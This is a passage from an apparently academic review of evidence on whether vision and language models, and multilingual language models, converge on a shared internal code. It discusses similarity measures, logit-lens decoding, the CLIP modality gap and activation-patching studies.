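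Huh and colleagues explain this convergence by treating a photograph and its caption as two records of the same events. A network that models either kind of record well has to capture regularities of the world behind it, so networks trained on different records should end up with similar representations. Each further task also rules out some representations, so a network that has to do many tasks has fewer options. They call the hypothesis Platonic after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. They accept that different senses may never lead to identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

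The agreement itself was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with k = 10. It found an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so on average between one and two neighbours in ten matched. The case for convergence therefore depends less on the level of agreement than on its growth as models improve.

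### Whether similarity grows with scale

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which bigger models can look more similar by chance. First, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in one network with all those in the other, are above zero even for unrelated networks, and they rise as the vectors gain dimensions relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

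To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole search for the best match many times. They took as a threshold t the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as 0. For example, a small model with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.17. A larger model with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55 gets only 0.11, so the apparent growth turns into a decline.

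Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

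Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can also remove real growth. The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the best real match. They measured the trend as a rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models. Calibrating the best match changed the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1 and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they instead calibrated the score at a fixed depth, the correlation kept its sign in all four families.

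Global convergence is therefore still an open question, though Shi and colleagues' results give little reason for confidence in it. Two of the model families had only three sizes each, and in the middle layers of BLOOMZ, normalising the vectors differently reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. Results from newer models also count against the original claim. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer followed the upward trend, and their alignment with DINOv2 levelled off.

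### Coarse and fine agreement

A collection of only 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so two networks can pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because they have few others to choose from. In a larger collection, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items to test whether the agreement would persist. The overlap between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared only the nearest (k = 1). Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

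The agreement survived when k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale, since ten neighbours among millions lie much closer than ten among a thousand. They saw the same pattern on another set of images, where the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But pairs of vision models lost overlap much more slowly, and pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights lost almost none. Agreement at a finer scale is harder for any pair of models, but models of the same type still agree far more often. If vision and language models had the same code, they should also agree at that scale.

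Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain the failure. Koepke and colleagues tested this by writing captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into object classes. Longer captions improved the match, but the gains stopped at about 100 to 250 words. They then correlated the full list of distances in one model with the list in the other. The match between vision and language models was only 51–58% as strong as the match between two vision models. Within a single class, six language models ordered the images' captions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So the language models share a consistent fine structure, but it differs from that of the vision models. The evidence fits separate codes with similar broad categories better than one common code.

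### Shared relations and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the least total length. On the same 204 pairs of models, neighbour overlap and tree overlap both stayed significant after calibration and tended to rise with model size.

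They then gave less credit to a shared link when its length differed between the networks. If a and b are the two lengths, each rescaled to the typical distances in its own network, the credit is

w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the credit to about 0.39. At τ = 0.01, a difference of only 1% reduces it to 0.37.

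| τ | Neighbour overlap left | Tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable, since no two networks' distances will match to within 1%. It is more telling that the growth with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. Bigger models seem to be more alike in which items they group together, but not in how far apart they place those items.

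The global half of this result is weaker than it appears, because the overlap between trees is mostly overlap between nearest neighbours. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The remaining links still matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs.

Shi and colleagues explain these disagreements by ordering the criteria by strength. A pair of networks that meets a stronger criterion exactly also meets the weaker ones, but not the reverse. These are four of the criteria, with the strongest at the top:

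| What must match | Changes to one space that make no difference |
|---|---|
| All distances | Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole space |
| All distances up to one scale factor | The same, and enlarging the whole space |
| The order of all distances | The same, and any stretching that keeps longer distances longer |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | The same, and any change that leaves every list of k intact |

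Huh and colleagues predict convergence of the kind in the top row, but their evidence comes from the bottom row. CKA belongs in the second row, and spanning trees are on a separate branch below the third.

Vision and language models differ in how they order distances, and not only by an uneven stretching that keeps the order the same. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of models by fitting the best order-preserving stretching to the distances. It explained a median of about 0.1% or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit explained.

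Even the strongest of these criteria, in the top row, allows the two embedding spaces to differ by a rotation, so two networks could meet it perfectly without sharing a code.

### Separate regions for images and text in CLIP

Although CLIP's training brings matching pictures and captions together, images occupy one region of the shared space and texts another, a separation known as the modality gap. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) credit Liang and colleagues with describing the gap in 2022, when they found that the two sets of vectors lie in separate cones.

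CLIP's training allows the gap because it compares pictures only with captions, never with other pictures. Suppose each vector has four entries, where the first two carry content, the third marks pictures and the fourth marks captions:

- dog picture: (1, 0, 2, 0)
- car picture: (0, 1, 2, 0)
- dog caption: (1, 0, 0, 2)
- car caption: (0, 1, 0, 2)

The dog picture has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the dog caption and 0 with the car caption, so the system picks the right caption. But the dog picture has a similarity of 0.8 with the car picture. CLIP can match a picture to the right caption even when the picture is far more similar to an unrelated picture than to that caption.

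Researchers use sparse autoencoders to test whether real CLIP vectors divide in this way. These small networks express each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted such features by how strongly they responded to images and to text. Features that responded mainly to images included one for repetitive patterns and one for objects that were partly ocean blue. Those that responded mainly to text included one for happy couples and one for strong emotion. Features that responded to both covered subjects such as people exercising and outdoor scenery. Most features fell into this shared group, but Yan and colleagues had defined it as everything within one standard deviation of the average, a range that contains the majority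 of values in most distributions.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in four models of this type, in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. Most features responded strongly to only one type of input. They also found "bridges" linking image features to text features. The two features in a linked pair tended to respond to matching images and captions, and they pointed in similar directions. On this account, much of CLIP's shared space consists of two vocabularies, one for images and one for text, with a correspondence between them.

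Dhimoïla and colleagues think the divided vocabulary is partly an artefact of the method, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors equally well. They added a small training penalty that favours dictionaries in which a picture and its caption use the same features. In artificial data with known features, the penalty helped recover shared features when they existed and made no difference when none were fully shared. For six CLIP-type models, it produced a dictionary in which most features were shared and a few strong private ones accounted for the gap.

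Deleting the private features nearly closed the gap. It changed the success rate at matching pictures with captions by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models, and by 0.125 in the sixth, the smaller of the two original CLIP models. Shared features also worked better for vector arithmetic. For example, adding the text "is not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby should give a sapphire. Adding the full text vector gives a result that resembles no real picture, because it includes the text-only features, whereas adding only the shared features gives a result that falls among the pictures.

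This is the best evidence in this line of work for a common code, because pictures and captions use the same directions and can be compared using the same vector operation. However, the penalty favours shared features by design, and the results concern reconstructions that capture roughly 75–88% of the variation in the original vectors. Engineers also trained the two encoders to match, and a list of shared features doesn't show whether CLIP encodes which property belongs to which object.

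### Alignment without a shared vehicle

Philosophers call the inner state that carries a content its vehicle. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA have no vehicles in common. Neither receives a vector from the other, and only the researcher's scoring program uses vectors from both. Even if their similarity structures aligned perfectly, the two models would still share no vehicles. A table of rail fares and a table of flight times might show the same cities as close together, because the same geography shaped both, but that wouldn't mean the railway and the airline keep their records in the same notation.

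Alignment scores also provide little evidence about format. They compare vectors as single points, regardless of any parts the vectors may have. A sentence-like code and a map-like code for the same thousand captions could produce identical lists of neighbours. A difference in how the two codes represent roles could show up only if the test items included pairs such as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog", and even then the score would reflect only how far apart the two sentences are.

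### Whether alignment fixes content

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment doesn't even settle what the vectors are about. They start from the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised for theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. Dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, but on a dark night a horse may cause it too. If causes alone fix content, the state represents "dog or horse", and someone who takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake. The chain of causes also includes the light the dog reflects and the pattern on the retina, and the correlation between the state and its causes doesn't single out the dog.

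Similarity scores have the same problem, since they measure only how patterns of activity vary with inputs. Suppose most photographs of wolves show snow and most captions about wolves mention it. Each wolf could then have the same neighbours in a vision model and a language model, whether the models' states represent wolves, snowy scenes or animals in snow. The matching neighbours wouldn't show which of these the states represent, because both models could be tracking the snow instead of the wolves.

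Landau and Keren look for a solution in theories that tie content to function. In the classical version, associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate or to help the organism respond to. This excludes language models, which did not evolve, and Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also create functions. Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but they could acquire it as some of his responses to the world succeeded. What a state represents then depends partly on the later processes that use it. To establish the content of a network's states, researchers would have to identify the vehicles, find the components that use them, and explain how they contribute to success or failure at a task.

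Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance as a practical instance of the disjunction problem, but the two are only loosely related. Chance similarity is a statistical error that shuffling the pairs can remove, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly and for good reason. Landau and Keren's main argument doesn't depend on this example.

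A defender of structural similarity can reply that the argument considers states one at a time. A dot on an unlabelled map represents Lyon because of its position among all the other dots, and needs no causal link to the city. With only a few dots, several assignments may fit. In the earlier four-concept example, swapping the mouse with the horse and the spoon with the truck would leave every distance the same. But with thousands of dots in an irregular pattern, perhaps only one assignment fits, and the whole pattern might then determine what each dot stands for.

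Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide the most useful evidence for this reply, because they tested how the structure affects a model's output as well as what shape it has. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to output that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation between the directions of a text-only language model and those of a vision-language model, then applied it to words they had left out of the fit. When they added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to the internal vectors for a photograph of a dog, the vision-language model's answer was that the photograph showed an elephant. A similar rotation worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text. The position of "elephant" relative to other words carried over to a new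 network and had the expected effect on its output, which partly supplies the functional evidence that Landau and Keren ask for.

The reply is still incomplete. Murphy and Brostow needed known pairs of words to fit the rotation, so structure alone did not determine what the codes represent. The two codes also remain distinct after the rotation aligns them. The matches between separately trained vision and language models are also coarse. Structure this coarse might determine that a state is about some kind of car, but not which kind.

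Even a perfect match in similarity structure across models and modalities would give little support to the language of thought hypothesis, because a space whose vectors get their content from their positions represents things the way a map does. Words work differently, since "Lyon" can refer to a city near Geneva without being written near the word "Geneva".

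## Evidence from decoding the middle layers: English or a neutral code

Similarity scores show which hidden states lie near each other, but not what those states contain. Inside a single multilingual model, researchers can also try to read the hidden states as words. Much of this work tests whether the shared region in the middle layers is in effect English. If it is, the network would resemble people as described by the view that they think in an internalised natural language and need no separate Mentalese, and its code would be language-like but not universal. If it isn't, the code might belong to no particular language, and we still wouldn't know its format.

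### The logit lens and the detour through English

The usual tool for decoding middle layers is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A network's output matrix normally turns only the last layer's hidden state into token scores, or logits. The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state to show which token the network would output if it stopped there.

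Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, an older family of models whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. They used only Chinese answers that are a single token and have a single-token English equivalent, so they could track the probability of both words from layer to layer. The largest model has 80 layers, and its hidden states went through three phases:

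- **Layers 1–40:** no word stood out, and the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary.
- **Layers 41–70:** the English word, "flower", was the most probable.
- **Layers 71–80:** the Chinese word, 花, took over.

Most other language combinations gave a similar pattern. The pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and in the Chinese version of that task the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English shrinks when a language has single tokens for its words.

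Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts rather than English words, and that English words lie nearest to those concepts because English dominated the training text. The concept space would then be biased towards English. They preferred this explanation to the English pivot hypothesis, in which the model translates its input into English, works in English and then translates the result, because the hidden states pointed only weakly towards the vocabulary. Until about layer 70, the states' alignment with the vocabulary's vectors was around 20% of the alignment among those vectors themselves, and it rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. Much of each state therefore lay in directions that the lens can't detect.

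### Why a word-reading tool returns words

A hidden state with no preference for English can still come out as an English word. Suppose every vector has three entries, one for the concept, one for the language and one for everything else, such as context. The output matrix contains these two vectors:

- flower: (4, 1, 0)
- 花: (3, −1, 0)

The hidden state (2, 0, 9) has a zero in the language entry. Multiplying its entries by the matching entries of each word vector and adding the products gives "flower" a score of 8 and 花 a score of 6, which convert to probabilities of 88% and 12%. "Flower" scores higher only because its word vector extends further in the concept direction. The 9, the largest entry in the hidden state, doesn't affect these probabilities.

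The lens can only return tokens. It multiplies every hidden state by the same matrix and ranks the same vocabulary, whether the state has the format of a sentence, a map or a set of magnitudes. Sometimes no token gets a high probability, as in the early layers of Llama-2, so a high probability for "flower" is evidence that the state carries information related to flowers. But that probability doesn't show that the state contains the English word as a symbol.

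More accurate lenses have the same limitation. The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which makes its output in early layers hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They use a thousand prompts to estimate how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer on average, then apply that estimate before the output matrix. The lens still produces a ranked list of single tokens, and most of the model's features lie outside the part of the hidden state it covers.

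Speech models provide a useful check because their input isn't text. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni at the positions where it processes sound. The clips and questions were in English, yet across 948 clips only 52.6% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers were English, and 38.5% were Chinese. On one music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30% of music clips but only 6% of the others, so the Chinese words weren't just common tokens that turn up everywhere. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model holds a concept and that the lens returns whichever token is nearest. If the model worked internally in English, that couldn't easily explain so much Chinese, though a mixture of English and Chinese might.

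Even where English appears, it often doesn't form sentences. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B the start of a French sentence about a boat. The lens returned English for the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun), but not for other parts of speech. A model that first composed its sentence in English would presumably need the articles and prepositions too. Each reading also concerns the next token at one position, so a series of English words across positions isn't an inner sentence.

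Decoding therefore shows that a particular tool can extract information from a hidden state, but not whether later layers use that information or in what form.

### Probes that disagree about the same hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how far the apparent inner language depends on the probe, meaning any method that estimates which language a hidden state belongs to. They applied several probes to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

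Two of Bayazit and colleagues' probes work by decoding. In the tests on ordinary text, they generated a few words from a middle layer with the logit lens and had a separate program identify the language. They repeated this with the tuned lens, which first passes the state through a correction trained to make it resemble the final layer's state. The third probe uses the geometry of the hidden states rather than decoded words. For each layer, they collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states. The probe then estimates which language's distribution a new state most likely came from.

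The probes often produced different results. On knowledge questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the geometric probe, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was widest between the middle and the third quarter of the layers, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but that result is hard to interpret. The lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may remove any sign of a detour through English. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason.

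Both kinds of probe can give correct results for the same state. Suppose, in the example above, that hidden states from French prompts have about 9 in their third entry and those from English prompts about 3. The geometric probe will assign (2, 0, 9) to French because it lies among the states from French prompts, while the lens will return "flower" because that word's vector matches the state best.

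Some of the English signal reflects the model and not just the tool. When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate between languages other than English, Llama-2 gave the English word a relatively high probability, Aya-23 a lower one, and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, the lowest. For Apertus, the decoding and geometric probes both indicated that English played a small part. But when the geometric probe assigned one of Apertus's states to a language other than the prompt's, it was almost always to a third language, not English. The clouds for the different languages probably overlap in those layers, so the probe has only slight evidence for choosing among them. Apertus is unlikely to be translating a Hindi question into some unrelated language before answering it.

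Bayazit and colleagues could examine versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus saved between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, and agreement between the probes stayed low throughout. In OLMo-2, a mainly English model, the geometric probe already separated the languages sharply in the earliest version, while the decoding results took the first 20–30% of training to settle.

Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which probe is right, because there is no independent record of a model's inner language to check against. The logit lens is biased towards languages whose word vectors are easy to reach. The geometric probe is also biased, because it was fitted to input languages and so tends to find them. The disagreement still weakens the strict English pivot hypothesis, because the main evidence for that hypothesis came from the logit lens. It is consistent with the idea of a concept space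 with an English bias, which predicts that a state can be read as English with the lens and as something else with a geometric probe.

### An English signal that arrives before the content

Part of the English signal may have nothing to do with meaning. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) selected texts that the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the hidden state at the last position of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one.

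When the successful run was a translation into English, the copied state began to switch the other run's output to English at layers 15 and 16. The gain in translation score rose from 8 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16. A state from a run on an unrelated text produced the same gain at layer 16, so the copied signal was a general instruction to write English. Whether the two runs had matching content began to matter only at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the state from the matching run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from an unrelated question left the model near chance. The model chose a specific language other than English later, at about layer 24. Two larger models showed the same order of stages, and the logit lens gave results consistent with it.

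The strict pivot hypothesis holds that the English in the middle layers is an English version of the content. An English signal that is the same for every text and comes before the content looks more like a default setting for the output. However, Qian and Scherrer changed only the last position. After they inserted a state from an unrelated text there, the model still produced a better translation of the text it was asked to translate, so it must have obtained the content from other positions, where that content could have taken an English-like form.

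### Language identity in every layer

If the shared region isn't English, it might be a neutral code, but such a code could still preserve the input language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) looked for language identity in every layer of the small model Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of the sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. They also trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from hidden states averaged in the same way. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88.

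Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main organising factor in the space, though they accept that the middle layers may also contain language-neutral content. Their comparison can't measure that content, because averaging so many sentences removes it. Suppose that the first number in a vector stands for content and the second for language:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
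| Sentence B | (3, 0) | (3, 10) |

The averages are (2, 0) for English and (2, 10) for Chinese, so every sentence is closest to its own language's average. But the Chinese version of A is closer to its English translation, at a distance of 10, than to the English version of B, at about 10.2. Wu and colleagues took this kind of result as evidence for a semantic hub. A strong language signal and a fully shared code for content can therefore exist in the same space.

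Sharing is also less complete for some languages than for others. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) fed the same questions to Llama 3 8B in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, and plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. Dutch and Italian stayed near English from the first layers to the last. Japanese and Korean started far from English, moved closer in the middle layers without fully merging, and then separated again.

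Tezuka and Inoue also searched for the neurons that move states into the shared region. Switching off the 1,000 most effective ones, about 0.2% of the total, removed most of the difference in similarity between pairs of translations and pairs of unrelated sentences. The sets differed by language. The Dutch and Italian sets shared 75% of their combined neurons, but the Dutch and Japanese sets shared only 39%. So the route into the shared region depends partly on the input language, even if the same layers process the content afterwards. However, Tezuka and Inoue assumed that the shared region was centred on English, so their results don't help decide between English and a neutral code.

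High similarity scores can hide such differences. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) compared the tree-like arrangement of sentences in different languages. In multilingual models, languages with large or medium amounts of training data had similar trees, while those with little data diverged, even though the cosine similarity between languages was high. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that the hidden states in its English–Finnish models seemed to crowd into a small region, which would make translations similar even without a shared meaning. It also found signs of sharing, since nearly 60% of neurons in the most neutral layers responded alike to both languages.

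The languages a model learns also affect how it arranges concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models that also learned a second language. Across 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models in where they placed new English concepts by more than the English-only models differed from one another, even after the researchers explicitly aligned the spaces. However, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites earlier evidence that multilingual models develop shared middle-layer representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in training. These findings are compatible if almost any mix produces a shared region but the particular languages influence where concepts lie within it, in which case the region would not be neutral among the languages that share it.

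### Concept and language in NLLB-200

The clearest attempt to separate the shared part from the language-specific part concerns NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating among 200 languages. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, examined a version with 600 million parameters. He took 101 basic concepts, such as water, night and dog, in 135 languages, and wrote the vector for each word in the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source text, as a sum:

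vector = overall average + concept part + language part + remainder

The concept part is the same for "water" in every language, and the language part is the same for every word in French. The remainder is whatever the other parts don't account for. Mathewson measured how much of the variation each part explained, first with each word alone and then with the word inserted into an English sentence, such as "I saw a … near the river."

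| | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

He also divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between versions of one concept in different languages. For words alone, the ratio was only 1.15, close to the 1.01 he got by shuffling the concept labels. Subtracting the language part raised it to 2.46. When he measured the distances between versions of a concept only across languages with different scripts, the subtraction raised the ratio by a similar factor, to 2.60, so shared spelling can't explain the improvement.

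A constant shift like this is closer to a common code than the rotation in the earlier four-concept example was. If the shift is at right angles to the directions a later component uses, that component can process French and Chinese words the same way, with no translation step. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, found a related pattern in the output vectors of three language models. Differences between languages formed roughly straight directions that were mostly separable but overlapped more for related languages.

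The remainder in NLLB-200 is substantial. It covers cases where a concept's position changes between languages in a way that no constant shift can describe. Words for people and natural phenomena matched best across languages, and pronouns and demonstratives such as "we" and "this" matched worst. Languages differ, for example, in whether their word for "we" includes the listener, so a perfect match would sometimes lose a real difference in meaning.

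The low language share in the second row comes partly from the English sentence, because attention mixes that shared context into each word. NLLB-200 was also trained to translate, which encourages a shared space much more directly than next-token prediction does. And the sum has no term for roles, such as who is chasing whom.

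## Evidence from swapping and steering internal states

Measurements of where vectors lie, such as Mathewson's, don't show whether the rest of the network handles the shared part the same way in every language. To find out, researchers change a hidden state while the network is running and see how the output changes. They either copy a hidden state from one run into another, which is called activation patching, or add a chosen vector to the hidden states, which is called steering.

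Patching is a stricter test of a common code than measuring similarity, because the result depends on the network's later layers. If a hidden state from a German prompt also works in a French one, the same later weights can process states from both prompts. Matching distances don't guarantee this, as the four-concept example showed.

A successful swap doesn't prove that two languages share a code. A network might have separate machinery for German and French, and a German state might activate the German machinery even inside a French prompt. So researchers need a swap that should work if the languages share a code and fail if they don't.

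### Swapping BOOK and LEMON

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for such a swap in Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers. Their prompts gave five example translations and then a word to translate. In one case, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for BOOK, and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for LEMON. (Capitals stand for a concept in any language.) Both prompts ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to start the answer. They copied the hidden state at this mark from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer:

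- **Layers 0–11:** LEMON in Chinese (柠檬), as if nothing had changed.
- **Layers 12–16:** LEMON in Italian ("limone").
- **Layers 17–31:** BOOK in Italian ("libro").

The copied state therefore carries the output language from about layer 12 and the concept only from about layer 17. Between those layers, it switches the answer to Italian, while the model still uses attention to get the concept from the French word. Before layer 12, the state seems only to mark the place for an answer. When Dumas and colleagues copied this early state from a prompt that paired random words in random languages, the model still gave the correct Chinese word. The order may depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues, whom they cite, found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

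Two hypotheses fit this result. If concept and language are independent, the state for a word is a sum:

z(BOOK, German) = z(BOOK) + z(German)

If a model's internal state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, and the two lie in separate sets of directions, either can change without the other. The model then needs only one route from concepts to words for each output language. If concept and language are entangled, the state can't be split this way, and the model needs a translation route for each ordered pair of languages. Ten languages would take 10 routes in the first case and 90 in the second.

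To transfer the concept but not the output language, they next copied states at the word itself. They replaced the states at the French word for LEMON with those from the last token of the German word for BOOK, from a chosen layer through to the last. When the copying started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". This result still fits both hypotheses, because an entangled model could have used a route from German to Chinese.

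### Averaging a concept over languages

The decisive test used an average. Dumas and colleagues took the BOOK states from five prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put their average in place of the French word for LEMON. If the states are sums, the concept part survives:

average state = z(BOOK) + average of the five language parts

Averaging the states from five source languages made the Chinese word for "book" more probable than using a single source language did. If the states were entangled, the average would be a blend of five different codes, and no mapping from one language to another should work well on it. The improvement also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. Averaging over five different German–Italian prompts brought no such improvement, so the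 gain came from mixing languages.

However, the average can work even if concept and language are not strictly independent. Suppose each state also has a remainder that depends on both, as in Mathewson's analysis of NLLB-200. If the remainders for five languages point in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks them to about 45% of their usual size (1/√5), while the concept part keeps its full length. The result shows that the languages share a large concept part, but each state may still contain such a remainder.

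The main experiment also has a flaw. Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the word that counted as the right answer.

In a further experiment, Dumas and colleagues gave the model a prompt listing words with their definitions, and replaced the states at the last word with the average for another concept. The model then wrote a definition of that other concept. By an automatic measure of similarity to dictionary definitions, these definitions were as good as those it wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly better. The averaged state thus contains enough information to describe the concept, not just to trigger one translation. But the concepts all came from a list of 200 picturable English words, so the experiment did not test words like "Waldeinsamkeit", German for the feeling of being alone in the woods, which may have no counterpart in other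 languages to average with.

### How the shared space develops during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test in *When Meanings Meet* with a design that avoids this flaw. When the target prompt was a translation from French into English, for example, they averaged over 42 ordered pairs of languages that included neither French nor English. They tested 398 nouns on 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, saved during its training on 4 trillion tokens. They counted only complete words, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

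For most language pairs, the model translated the averaged concept at least as accurately as the word itself, and this held from early in training. Körner and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first learned a separate code for each language and merged them later.

Another test used states from a prompt that only copied English words. If the shared code were English, these states should have worked best for every output language. When the output was English, they worked best at first. When it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This counts against the view that the model must turn a concept into English before using it.

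Patching helped most when the model answered in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, so some languages connect to the shared space better than others. Exact translations became more frequent in the last tenth of training, when the data included sentences aligned across many languages.

Native speakers then checked the answers and found that some of the gains did not come from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". The unpatched model could answer "avocado", but with the averaged state it answered "attorney", the meaning the test expected, because averaging had removed the ambiguity. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in both languages, such as "tour", French for "tower". Part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same explanation, so the improvement is weaker evidence for a common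 code than the fact that the model can translate from an averaged state at all.

Wrong answers were more often partly right, such as "dress" instead of "skirt", than completely wrong. These errors are easy to explain if concepts are positions in a space where similar meanings are close together, but a model with separate symbols could also confuse similar words when choosing its output. Tests on Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B suggest that the results extend beyond EuroLLM.

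### Sums, code, pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues looked for a common code across inputs that differ much more than French and Chinese. They state the semantic hub hypothesis as an inequality:

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

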